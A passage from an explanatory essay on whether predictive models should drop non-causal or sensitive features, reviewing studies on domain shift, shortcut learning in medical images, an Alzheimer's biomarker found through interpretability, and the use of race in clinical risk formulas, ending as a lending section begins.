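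A drop in accuracy in a new place doesn't by itself show that a feature should be removed, though, because the cases there may be harder for any model. The developer needs to compare models with and without the feature in the new place. If the model with the feature still does better there, removing the feature would have been a mistake for that place.

### All features against causal features

People often recommend keeping only features that cause the target. In theory, this protects a model against large changes. If the features include every cause, and the new place changes the values of those causes but not how they produce the target, a predictor based on that process has the smallest worst-case error.

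In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested the recommendation on 16 classification tasks using records on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly influenced the target and the reverse was hard to argue. A wider "arguably causal" set added features whose influence was plausible but uncertain, or might run both ways. The full set also included features that were effects of the target and features with no known causal link to it. The table shows how they sorted the features for two tasks.

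| Feature set | High income | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 4 features: age, sex, race, birthplace | 4 features: sex, education, former smoking, marital status |
| Arguably causal | 15, including occupation and education | 17, including obesity and diet |
| All | 23, including marital status and insurance from an employer | 25, including high blood pressure and heart disease |

For income, the new domain was New England, which the training data left out. For diabetes, it was racial groups absent from the training data. Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison and chose among them by their accuracy in the training domain, as a developer would have to do without data from the new one.

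In all 16 tasks, the full set of features gave the highest accuracy in both the original domain and the new one, within the margin of error. In seven tasks, models restricted to causal features did little more than predict the most common outcome. Accuracy also fell significantly less between domains with all features in seven tasks. It fell less with the causal set only for hospital deaths, where accuracy was stable because the model predicted the majority outcome.

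In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025; presented at ICLR 2026) compared the same three feature sets on several of these tasks. The table shows average accuracy for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and for an ordinary neural network.

| Feature set | XGBoost, home | XGBoost, new domain | Network, home | Network, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2% | 69.9% | 80.5% | 69.7% |
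| Arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% | 81.9% | 73.8% |
| All | 85.2% | 77.0% | 83.6% | 73.3% |

Nearly all the gain in new domains came from adding the arguably causal features. Adding the remaining features raised XGBoost's accuracy in those domains by 0.3 points and lowered the network's by 0.5. So the evidence against keeping only undisputed causes is much stronger than the evidence against removing features with no plausible causal role.

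Averages also hide differences between tasks. With all features and more careful tuning, Reddy and colleagues' network scored 82.9% on income in the regions it was trained on and 81.5% in New England. On diabetes, it scored 87.7% for the racial groups it was trained on and 83.2% for new ones.

Nastl and Hardt removed features with no clear causal role one at a time. Accuracy in the new domain fell significantly when they removed marital status from the income task, or opinions on topics such as abortion and gun control from the task of predicting who votes. Adding effects of the target to the causal features also improved accuracy in the new domain in each of five tasks, though models that used only these effects did extremely badly there in two of the five.

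Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of the features in each of 14 tasks. Subsets beat the full set in only one task, predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly in an online learning program called ASSISTments. The new domain consisted of different schools, and every winning subset lacked the feature recording which skill the question tested, such as rounding. Leaving this feature out helped even though it is causal. The skill affects whether a student answers correctly, but the mix of skills differed greatly between schools.

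Many of the 16 new domains were groups within one survey or one set of hospital records, divided by race, education, body weight or type of insurance, rather than new places. Everyone in such a survey answers the same questions, and the same organisation codes the answers. Data from a new hospital with different machines may differ much more, so the results do not show that a model can safely keep every feature there.

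### Why the extra features helped

A simple explanation from Nastl and Hardt is that the domains may differ mainly in how common each kind of person is. If people with the same features have the same probability of the outcome in both domains, the best predictor in the original domain is also the best in the new one. A developer should then use all the features to approximate that predictor as closely as possible.

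In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied that the experiments do not contradict causal theory. For three tasks with especially large gaps between the causal and full sets, they examined how much each feature's link to the target changed between domains. The link changed little or not at all for many non-causal features. It changed a great deal for several features that Nastl and Hardt had called causal, including race and birthplace in the income task.

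Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the causal labels were wrong or some unrecorded factor affected both the features and the target. But the link between one cause and the target can also change because other causes have changed, even if the causal process has not. If smoking were much more dangerous to people exposed to asbestos, its link with disease would be stronger in a town with an asbestos factory. A change in a feature's link with the target is therefore weak evidence that somebody mislabelled the feature.

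Their simulation shows when causal features do win. The target is

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of non-causal features with weights b, and s is the strength of their link to the target. In training s = 1. When s stayed at 1 in the new domain, the model with all the features did better, and when the link reversed to s = −1, the causal model did better.

If r averages zero and is unrelated to x, and there is plenty of training data, the break-even point is s = 1/2. The causal model misses s(b·r), and the full model overstates the contribution of r by (1 − s)(b·r). The full model therefore has the smaller squared error when the link between the non-causal features and the target retains more than half its strength.

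Reddy and colleagues propose a different reason to keep non-causal features, which is that they can stand in for an unrecorded common cause, or hidden confounder. In the task of predicting who receives food stamps, for example, state economic policy might affect both household incomes and the chance of receiving help. A numerical example adapted from their simulation shows how this works. A hidden factor U affects a recorded feature X and the target Y:

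X = 0.3U + noise

Y = X − 2U + noise.

Suppose two training regions are the same size, and U averages −2 in one and 2 in the other. Within each region, U and each noise term have variance 1, and people with higher X tend to have higher Y. But the region with the higher average X has a much lower average Y, so a single line fitted to both regions slopes downwards. In a new region where U averages 4, this line has a mean squared error of 37.6.

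Adding a feature P, equal to U plus noise of variance 1, makes the weight on X positive, as it should be, and reduces the error in the new region to 5.3. P has no effect on Y, so a strict causal rule would remove it, which would raise the error sevenfold. However, P helps only while it stays correlated with U. If recording practices in the new region made P unrelated to U but left its average and variance the same as in training, keeping P would raise the error to about 74.

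This mechanism is sound, but Reddy and colleagues do not establish that it explains the results on real data. They claim to prove that, with a hidden confounder, predictive information depends only on how informative the features are within each region and how well the predictor uses them. The proof combines two inequalities that can both hold only if each is an equality, so it covers only a special case. They also estimate how much information the region adds about the outcome once the features are known. In seven of their eight data sets the estimate is about 2, although it cannot exceed 1 for a yes-or-no outcome.

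A smaller set of features can predict better than the full set. The Markov boundary is the smallest set that contains all the information the features carry about the target. In simulations, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* found that restricting a model to the true boundary often improved its predictions substantially, especially when there were many features and few mattered. But boundaries estimated from the data rarely beat the full set.

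Nastl and Hardt had similar trouble when they used algorithms to identify causes. The algorithms usually found none, but one named the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, when surely it is mostly unemployment that reduces the weeks worked. A developer could gain from removing the right features and still do worse by removing the ones such an algorithm selects.

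### Shortcuts in medical images

Tables of survey answers contain only what somebody chose to record, but an X-ray also contains traces of the machine, the technician and the patient's position. Any of these may be linked to disease at one hospital and not at another.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested them on images from Indiana University. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images came from patients with pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images.

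The measure of performance was AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on held-out images from those hospitals but 0.815 in Indiana. Another network correctly identified which of the two hospitals an image came from more than 99.9% of the time.

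A model that ignored the lungs and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate would have an AUROC of 0.861 on the two training hospitals. Most pairs of patients in that test consist of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it, so recognising the hospital is enough to rank them correctly. But a doctor at Mount Sinai already knows the hospital and needs help working out which patients there have pneumonia, so much of the accuracy measured even at the training hospitals would have been of little use.

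To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues also made pneumonia ten times as common in the training data from one hospital as in the data from the other. Accuracy rose on held-out images from those two hospitals but not on images from Indiana. This is stronger evidence than the fall in accuracy alone, which might have reflected differences between the patients.

Yet hospital identity can be a real predictive signal. In the sepsis task that Nastl and Hardt used, removing it from the features lowered accuracy in the new domain. Patients in that domain had a different length of stay in intensive care, so a hospital's usual sepsis rate could still be informative.

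Researchers building COVID-19 detectors often took images of infected patients from one source and images of uninfected patients from another, so a network could score well by telling the sources apart. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) reported that their networks had an AUROC of about 0.99 on held-out images from the training source but only between 0.7 and 0.8 on images from elsewhere. The networks relied partly on text markers on the images and on how patients were positioned. Developers who suspected those features were right, despite the near-perfect score on held-out images.

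A network's accuracy also may not show why the features it uses are predictive. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024), in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, deliberately chose absurd targets, training networks to tell from knee X-rays whether people drank beer or ate refried beans. The AUROC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. Beer is unlikely to leave a distinctive mark on the knee, so the networks were presumably using other information in the images, which also revealed each person's sex and race and the clinic that took the X-ray.

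The study is a good warning against treating a successful prediction as a medical discovery, but it does not show that the predictions would fail elsewhere. If men drink more beer than women and their knees look different, a network could use sex to predict beer drinking wherever those differences exist. If the network instead recognised images from a clinic in a city where people drink a lot of beer, that signal would not help at a new clinic. Held-out accuracy cannot distinguish these explanations because the images all came from one research project, the Osteoarthritis Initiative.

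### New uses and new record systems

A feature can predict well in new hospitals and still be dangerous in a new use. Nastl and Hardt describe a well-known case in which researchers wanted to identify pneumonia patients who could safely be treated at home. In the researchers' data, which covered 78 hospitals in 23 US states, patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients because hospitals sent them to intensive care and treated them aggressively.

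Asthma therefore reliably predicted a lower risk of death under that policy, and a test at another hospital with the same policy would probably have confirmed the link. But using a model to send patients with asthma home because of their low death rate would have taken away the treatment that kept it low. Caruana and colleagues pointed out this problem in 2015, and they were right to distrust the feature for deciding whom to send home.

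Removing asthma would not have fully fixed the problem, because the model might then have assigned these patients an average risk when, untreated, their risk could be higher. Estimating their risk at home would require data on patients treated at home, or reliable knowledge of how much the intensive care had helped.

Nastl and Hardt also discuss a different kind of failure, which Nestor and colleagues (2019) found when they trained models on intensive-care records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. When the hospital changed its record system in 2008, the way it recorded measurements changed too, and models trained on the raw features became much less accurate.

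Models held up surprisingly well if their features first combined different records of the same bodily measurement. This kept the medical information and removed most of the dependence on how the old system stored it. Deleting every raw feature that changed in 2008 would have discarded the medical information too.

### DNA fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

A feature and a disease can have a stable link because a common cause affects both, just as the moon causes both moonlight and tides. *Feature salience* (2026) gives the example of searching for biomarkers, which are measurable signs of disease.

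Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026, describes a surprising candidate signal. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, examined Pleiades, a model from the biology company Prima Mente. Pleiades analyses fragments of DNA found in the blood and methylation, a chemical change to DNA that helps control which genes are active.

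Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's disease to methylation but not to fragment length, so Goodfire expected methylation to matter most. They used a sparse autoencoder, as Marks and colleagues had with biographies, to find which of the classifier's internal features drove the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of its performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

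A developer who kept only signals with established support might have removed those features. Goodfire instead tested fragment length separately in a simple statistical model. They started with 2,478 measures of length in different parts of the genome and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful in repeated samples of the training data. The training group had 81 people, about half of them with Alzheimer's. The test group had 25 people from a separate study, OPTIMA, and differed from the training group in age and in how doctors had made the diagnosis. The table shows the results in the test group.

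| Features used | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell type of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length did better than guessing in people from a different study, which would be unlikely if the signal were only a quirk of the training group. But the estimate is very uncertain. If 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's, moving one of those 12 from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by about 0.08. The intervals for length and methylation also overlap widely, so the trial does not show that length is the better signal.

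The new setting was also fairly close to the original one. OPTIMA, the Oxford Project to Investigate Memory and Ageing, and the training data both came from Oxford. If local clinics handled blood from patients and healthy volunteers differently in both studies, fragment length could reflect the handling. Goodfire used each person's relative ranking of lengths across the genome to reduce the effect of laboratory differences, but still acknowledges that length may track a confounder or an artefact of data collection instead of the disease.

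The final classifier did no better than chance at detecting Parkinson's disease, with an AUROC of 0.51. This suggests that it had not simply learned a general sign of brain disease. It would also suggest that the classifier had not learned a general difference between patients' and volunteers' samples, but only if the Parkinson's study had handled its samples the same way as the others.

Both companies have an interest in a positive result. Goodfire presents the finding as a demonstration of its own methods, and GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports that Prima Mente is developing Pleiades for diagnosis and has begun a clinical study at 15 sites in the UK. Prima Mente reports that Pleiades detects early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's with 89% success, but that figure is for the whole model, not fragment length alone. The pilot is a good reason to keep fragment length in further trials, but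 it is too small to justify relying on fragment length for diagnosis.

### What published cases leave out

We cannot tell from these cases how often a surprising feature turns out to be sound. Researchers are more likely to write up a model that diagnosed pneumonia by recognising the hospital than one whose odd feature made no difference. Companies have more reason to announce a surprising biomarker that worked than one that failed.

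Selective publication can mislead readers about how often surprising features hold up in new places. Suppose developers test 1,000 odd-looking features in new places, and 800 hold up while 200 fail. If they publish 2% of the successes and 30% of the failures, readers will see 16 successes and 60 failures. They would conclude that 79% of such features fail, although the true figure is 20%. If developers instead published successes at a higher rate than failures, readers would underestimate the failure rate.

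Case reports also tend to omit a comparison with the same model trained without the suspect signal. A pneumonia model's AUROC fell from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana, but that drop doesn't show how well the model would have done there if its designers had hidden signs of which hospital an image came from. Hiding those signs might also have removed useful detail from the lungs. In the Alzheimer's trial, Goodfire tested length alone and with other signals, but did not retrain Pleiades without it.

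Nastl and Hardt provide better evidence of how often surprising signals hold up, because they took nearly all of their 16 tasks from an existing benchmark and reported every result. But the benchmark's designers had selected data sets with usable records and clearly defined domains. The results are a reasonable guide to similar surveys and health records, but a poor one to hospital images, where a network can find features that nobody has listed.

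## Medical risk models with and without race

Researchers have compared several medical models with and without race, because hospitals and professional bodies have removed it from formulas that doctors already used.

### Why race went in and why it came out

Developers usually added race to risk models because results differed between racial groups in their data, often without knowing why. Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020) collected examples from across medicine in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. One calculator estimated a low-risk white patient's chance of dying from a heart bypass operation at 0.492%, and an otherwise identical Black patient's at 0.586%. Its developers acknowledged that they did not know the mechanism. A heart-failure score added three points for patients who were not Black, and the American Heart Association gave no reason. More points meant a higher estimated risk of death,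 so doctors who used the score to allocate care might have given Black patients less.

Vyas and colleagues argued that race is an unreliable proxy for genetic difference and that many of these formulas may direct attention and resources towards white patients. A prediction can also help preserve the pattern it is based on. For example, one calculator gave Black and Hispanic women a lower chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean. A doctor who trusted it might not offer them the attempt, and women who are not white already have more caesareans. Marital status and type of insurance also predicted success in the study behind the calculator, but the developers left them out of it.

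Race can be informative even if all these objections are right. *Ethnic diversity in precision medicine* notes that race and ethnicity are associated with health behaviour, environmental exposures, access to care and wider social conditions. A formula that includes none of these can use race as a rough proxy for them. If doctors keep less complete records for some groups, race can also indicate how reliable the other entries in a patient's record are.

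The economist Charles Manski argues in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) that race's predictive value is enough to justify using it, whether or not race causes the disease. If doctors know the true risks, ignoring race never helps patients on average, and it does harm whenever it leads to a different decision.

*What is the general Welfare?* (2025) lists four common arguments for removing race: it is a social concept, it has no established causal link to the illness, using it may worsen inequities, and many people find its use offensive. Manski's reasoning answers the first two well. It is less decisive about the others because it assumes that the probabilities are right and applies to one patient at a time, so it doesn't settle who should receive a scarce organ.

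### Three re-analyses of cancer models

*Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction* (Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues, 2025) re-examined a model that estimates a woman's six-year risk of advanced breast cancer. Doctors use it to decide how often to screen and whether to add other scans. The data covered 931,186 women and nearly 3.3 million mammograms. The researchers refitted the model without race and ethnicity, keeping age, family history, past biopsies, body mass index and breast density. Each version classified women as intermediate or high risk if their estimated risk was above that version's 75th percentile.

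The table shows results for women screened every year. The first column is the number of advanced cancers the model without race predicted, divided by the number that occurred.

| Group | Predicted ÷ observed, without race | Women flagged, with race | Women flagged, without race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.61 | 58.5% | 24.1% |
| Asian | 1.28 | 3.4% | 10.2% |
| Hispanic | 0.97 | 16.3% | 13.8% |
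| White | 1.08 | 14.5% | 18.9% |

Without race, the model predicted 51 advanced cancers a year per 100,000 Black women, but 83 occurred. Among women who developed advanced cancer, removing race lowered the share the model flagged from 75.3% to 47.5% for Black women and raised it from 6.1% to 16.7% for Asian women.

With race included, the ratio of predicted to observed cancers was 1.00 in every group. A logistic regression with a separate term for each group automatically matches each group's total in the data used to fit it, so this result is less informative than the 0.61 ratio for Black women without race. That ratio shows how much of their higher risk the other features failed to capture.

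A developer who checked only how well the model ranked patients would have missed the problem. Overall AUROC fell from 0.682 to 0.677, and among Black women it rose from 0.653 to 0.656. Everyone in a racial group has the same value for race, so removing it can lower the whole group's risk estimates while barely changing how its members rank relative to each other.

Both versions of the model flagged just under a fifth of all women and ranked them about equally well, so removing race probably affected which women's cancers were flagged more than the total number of cancers flagged. Even in the high-risk category, the average six-year risk was under 1%, so most of the additional Black women flagged by the model with race would have had extra scans, and sometimes biopsies, without having advanced cancer. Kerlikowske and colleagues favour keeping race, but they did not measure the harms of this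 extra testing or determine the best threshold for flagging.

The evidence on colorectal cancer is more mixed. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) studied 4,230 patients in Southern California whose cancer had been surgically removed. It compared four ways to predict recurrence within three years: leaving race out, adding race and its interaction with cancer stage, letting race interact with every feature, and fitting a separate model for each racial or ethnic group.

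Without race, the model was well calibrated overall but not for Black patients, whose calibration slope was 1.51. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a higher one means the predictions are too close together, so they are too high for low-risk patients and too low for high-risk ones. Adding race and its interaction with stage lowered the slope to 1.09.

The next table compares these two models when doctors follow up intensively on anyone with an estimated risk of at least 5%. Net benefit is the credit for each recurrence flagged minus a small penalty for each false alarm, expressed as a percentage of the best possible score.

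| Group | Recurrences missed, without race | Recurrences missed, with race | Net benefit, without race | Net benefit, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 7.9% | 62.7% | 60.4% |
| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% | 72.5% | 70.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% | 65.7% | 67.5% |
| All | 7.2% | 7.3% | 65.4% | 64.6% |

Adding race reduced missed recurrences in all three minority groups and increased them among white patients. These percentages come from small numbers. Based on a rough count from the recurrence rates, the model with race missed about ten more recurrences among white patients and about nine fewer among everyone else. Net benefit fell for Black patients because the extra false alarms outweighed the one additional recurrence found. Khor and colleagues conclude that simply omitting race may harm minority patients.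 The calibration results support this, but neither model had a general advantage in net benefit.

Using race in more complex ways did not help. The model with all the interactions had a calibration slope of only 0.58 for Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, and the separate models did similarly badly. That group had only 490 patients, too few for either method to estimate so many weights.

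*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) examines one reason why race might improve predictions. A patient's recorded family history of colorectal cancer can be incomplete, because some patients don't know their relatives' history and some doctors don't ask. A record of no family history is therefore weaker evidence of low risk in groups whose histories are less complete. Including race in the model can correct for this, as group membership did in Khani and Liang's example.

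The study followed 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States for ten years. Black participants had slightly more colorectal cancer than white participants (1.5% versus 1.3%), but fewer reported an affected relative (5.9% versus 8.4%) and more said they did not know. A reported family history multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.74 for white participants and by 0.98 for Black participants, so it predicted cancer only among white participants.

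A model without race used one compromise multiplier, 1.26, for everyone, and so underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for white ones. Adding race, and letting the weight on family history depend on it, corrected the calibration and raised the proportion of Black people in the half of participants with the highest predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%. Ranking improved slightly, with AUROC rising from 0.606 to 0.613.

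Missing histories alone are unlikely to explain the result. Suppose 10% of people have a relative with colorectal cancer, which multiplies their own risk by 1.74, and 40% of them don't report it. They are too few to raise the average risk much in the large group reporting no history, so the multiplier falls only to about 1.69. It would fall close to 1 only if many people also reported a family history they don't have, or if the groups differed in some other way. Zink and colleagues got similar results when they coded family history differently and when they added income, education and insurance. They acknowledge that other factors may contribute, including differences in screening and access to care. Their evidence that race improved calibration is therefore stronger than their evidence about why it did.

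### Kidney function, where race adjusted a measurement

Researchers can check the cancer models' predictions against later diagnoses. Other formulas use race to convert a test result into an estimate of how well an organ is working now. If the conversion is wrong, patients can look healthier or sicker than they are. Their records will contain the same error, so checking the formula requires a better measurement of organ function.

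Kidneys filter creatinine, a waste product, out of the blood. Laboratories use its concentration in the blood to estimate the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of blood the kidneys filter each minute. In the studies behind the standard formulas, Black participants had higher creatinine levels on average than others with the same measured GFR. The developers therefore multiplied Black patients' estimates by 1.21 in an older formula and 1.16 in one from 2009. Greater muscle mass was one proposed explanation, but Vyas and colleagues cite analyses that cast doubt on that explanation.

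Doctors can check these estimates against a more direct test, which measures how fast the kidneys clear an injected substance. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, made this comparison with 4,050 people from 12 studies. The participants' measured GFR averaged 76 millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size. The table shows the median error of each creatinine formula in the same units.

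| Formula | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 formula with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| Same formula, multiplier dropped | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| Refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The old race multiplier overcorrected for Black patients, but dropping it caused a larger error in the opposite direction. Refitting the formula without race reduced that error by making estimates worse for everyone else. The difference in error between the two groups was 3.2 with race and 7.6 with either formula that left it out. On this evidence, race carried real information about kidney function, and removing it from the creatinine formula widened the gap in accuracy between the groups.

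Measuring cystatin C as well as creatinine reduced the problem. Kidneys filter both substances from the blood, but cystatin C levels depend much less on race. Inker and colleagues found that a formula without race that used both substances was more accurate than one using creatinine alone and had a smaller gap between groups. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a meta-analysis, found the same average error of 1.8 in both groups for formulas using both substances, though the estimate for Black participants was very imprecise. The main obstacle is that the cystatin C test costs more and fewer laboratories offer it.

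According to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, a task force of two US kidney organisations spent ten months comparing 26 approaches. It considered accuracy, the availability of tests, the consequences for care and patients' views. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* reports that the task force recommended that all US laboratories immediately adopt the refitted creatinine formula.

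Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, defends the old formula because it led to the same treatment for Black and other patients with the same measured GFR. The new formula is projected to remove a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease from 5.51 million adults who are not Black. Since it overestimates their kidney function on average, some of them probably have the disease and could miss treatment. The task force's choice is harder to defend as an improvement in accuracy than as a judgment about which errors do more harm.

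Kidney transplants show why the direction of an error matters. In the United States, patients not yet on dialysis can start to accumulate waiting time for a kidney once their estimated GFR is 20 or lower. If the 2009 formula gave 19 before the race multiplier, a Black patient's estimate became 22, so the patient could not yet start accumulating time. In July 2022, the national transplant network banned estimates that include race. From January 2023, it also required hospitals to give Black candidates credit for the time they would have accumulated under a formula without race.

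Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues studied the effect of this credit among 181,314 transplant candidates (HealthDay, 2026). More than 21,000 Black candidates were credited with extra waiting time, a median of 1.7 years (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The policy was associated with 5.3 additional transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates (epocrates, *Race-neutral kidney function policy boosts transplant access for Black patients*, 2026). ConsultantLive reports no significant change in transplants from deceased donors for other candidates. Because kidneys are scarce, giving one person priority must delay another, but that delay may have been spread over too many people to detect.

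These gains came from both changing the formula and restoring lost waiting time, but missing records limited them. At one hospital, described in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, only 109 of 274 eligible Black patients received credit for lost waiting time. Another 104 lacked the laboratory records needed to prove they qualified.

The US network has also stopped using a donor's race to rate donated kidneys. Race had been included because kidneys from Black donors failed more often, for reasons the rating's developers did not explain. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* found that after the 2024 change, the number of Black donors' kidneys in the worst-rated band fell from 1,519 to 770 in a year. Hospitals used 71.5% of all kidneys from Black donors, up from 66.9%, while use of other donors' kidneys rose by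 two percentage points. It will take years to establish whether the additional kidneys last as well as others. Some doctors have proposed testing donors for variants of a gene called APOL1, a more specific risk factor, instead of using race as a proxy.

### Lung function and the definition of normal

Even measuring lung function directly does not settle whether to use race. A spirometer accurately measures how much air a person can breathe out, but doctors judge the patient by the ratio of that volume to the volume a formula predicts for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height.

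*Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues, 2025) traces the use of race in spirometry to Samuel Cartwright, a plantation physician who compared the lung function of enslaved Black Americans and free white Americans. He found it was about 20% lower in the enslaved group and treated this as evidence that they were suited to slavery. In 1974 a study of asbestos workers reported a 13% difference without properly accounting for social and environmental conditions. Manufacturers later built versions of that figure into spirometers around the world.

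Suppose a man's expected volume, given his age, sex and height, is 4.0 litres, and he breathes out 3.2. His result is 80% of the expected volume. If the formula lowers the expected volume by 13% because he is Black, the same breath is 92% of it, and a doctor may see no reason to investigate.

The race correction might predict the average lung volume of Black people perfectly and still be the wrong standard. If malnutrition, poor housing or polluted air have reduced their lung function, the formula counts that damage as normal. A doctor wants to know what a patient's lungs would be like without the damage, which no data set records directly. This is the strongest medical case for distrusting a feature that predicts accurately, because the lung volumes it predicts may already reflect the damage.

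In 2023 the main European and American respiratory societies endorsed lung-function equations that average across groups instead of using race. Horsfall and colleagues review studies of the change's projected effects. Waits for a lung transplant would shorten by 4.3 days for Black and Asian candidates and lengthen by 1.1 days for Hispanic and white candidates. Eligibility for disability compensation would double among Black adults and fall by a quarter among white adults. Lung disease should also be diagnosed earlier in Black patients.

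But a lower score can also disqualify someone from firefighting or make an operation look too dangerous. When American surgeons considered hypothetical lung cancer cases, the new equations reduced referrals of Black patients for surgery from 79% to 53%. Most of these figures come from simulations or invented cases, so they indicate who might gain or lose rather than what has happened to patients. An average across groups may also be the wrong standard. If some of the difference in lung volume is harmless, the new equations will label some healthy people as impaired.

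### Whether race changes decisions

A large improvement in calibration may do patients little good if it doesn't change their treatment. In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) therefore ask how many decisions race changes and how much each change is worth.

They count the benefit of treating someone who has the disease as 1 unit and the cost of treating anyone as c. Treating a person with risk r is then worth r − c on average, so the best threshold t for treatment equals c, and a wrong decision loses the difference between r and t. For example, doctors may offer statins, which lower cholesterol, when a patient's risk of cardiovascular disease exceeds 7.5%. If a model without race estimates a patient's 9% risk as 7%, the patient misses treatment worth only 0.015 units.

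The table shows their results for three existing models. The last two columns are in units per 10,000 people.

| Disease and decision | Same decision with or without race | Benefit of the model without race | Added benefit of using race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease, statins | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Breast cancer, preventive drugs | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Lung cancer, CT screening | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

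Most people are far enough from the threshold that race does not change their decision, and those whose decisions do change have little at stake because they are close to it. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in an earlier analysis. Asian Americans with a 1% estimated risk under a model without race actually had diabetes about 2% of the time, and adding income, insurance and family history did not correct the underestimate. Yet if each screening costs $100, using race was worth only about $1.50 per person overall, nearly $8 per Asian American, and almost nothing per Black or Hispanic person. A benefit that small may not justify using race if doing so reduces patients' trust in their doctors.

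This argument fails when treatment is scarce. If only the riskiest quarter of people could have statins, the threshold would rise to 12%, and a patient at that threshold would lose 0.045 units by going without them. Coots and colleagues estimate that using race would then add about 80 units per 10,000 Black patients to a baseline of 533. Scarcity therefore makes both race and any error in how the formula uses it matter more.

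Their calculations assume that the models with race give the correct risks. If doctors diagnose a disease less often in one group, including race can make the estimates worse because the model can learn that bias. They created the versions without race by averaging the original predictions across groups, whereas a newly trained model might recover some of the lost information from other features.

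The small gains may not extend to the breast cancer model that Kerlikowske and colleagues studied, either. Removing race from that model reduced the share of Black women flagged by 34 percentage points, so it changed far more decisions. The thresholds were percentiles of estimated risk, which may not be where the benefits and harms of extra screening balance. The women whose category changed may therefore have had more to gain or lose than patients close to a well-chosen threshold.

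A developer can also use race in one part of a decision and limit its effect in another. A lung-screening model examined in *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models* combines a person's risk of dying from lung cancer with their life expectancy. Removing race made the model underestimate African Americans' cancer risk. But keeping it lowered their estimated life expectancy, which put some of them just below the screening cutoff of 16.2 days of life gained, with an average of 15.5. The proposed remedy keeps the accurate estimates but does not let a shorter life expectancy linked to race disqualify anyone.

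Changing many decisions doesn't always change outcomes much either. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) examines a calculator that helps doctors decide whether to use a catheter to test a feverish child for a urinary infection. Its developers had replaced race with two clinical features, the duration of the fever and any previous infection. The recommendation changed for 34 of 112 Black children, usually in favour of testing, and for 43 of 180 other children, usually against it.

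The new version identified infected children at more equal rates across groups. But when the researchers combined the likely results of testing and treatment into a single score, with 1 as the best outcome, both versions averaged 0.950. The score relied on estimated financial costs and a simplified account of what doctors do, so it may have missed some harms. Because the developers added two features when they removed race, the result supports replacing race with better clinical information more than simply deleting it.

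## Lending and hiring when information is withheld

Hospitals and professional bodies chose to remove race from medical formulas, but since the 1970s federal law has forbidden American lenders to consider an applicant's race or sex. For ordinary personal loans, lenders may not even record either.

### How a blind model can misjudge women

A simple example comes from *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by a co-author of the lending simulation described below. In the example, women repay more reliably than men with the same work experience, so a woman with three years of experience is as likely to repay as a man with five. But about 80% of past borrowers are men. The table adds invented repayment rates and assumes that men make up 80% of borrowers at each level of experience. The lender approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is at least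 90%.

| Applicant | Actual chance of repaying | Blind model's estimate | Estimate after balancing the sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
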